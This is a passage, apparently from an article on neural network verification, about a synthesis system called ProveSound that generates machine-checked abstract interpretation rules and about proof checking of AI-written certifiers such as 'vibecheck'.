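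The synthesis system comes closer to removing the need for proof expertise, but only for operations that ProveSound can handle. For these operations, a user who knows no abstract interpretation could describe a function and receive a rule that has a machine-checked guarantee but may be loose. For GELU, the user would have had to notice that the function falls before it rises.

AI-written code makes independent checking more valuable because people can produce certifiers faster than anyone can review them. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is to require competing tools to output a proof with every "unsat". A proof checker would apply the same test to vibecheck's answers as to those of a tool that experts had written line by line.
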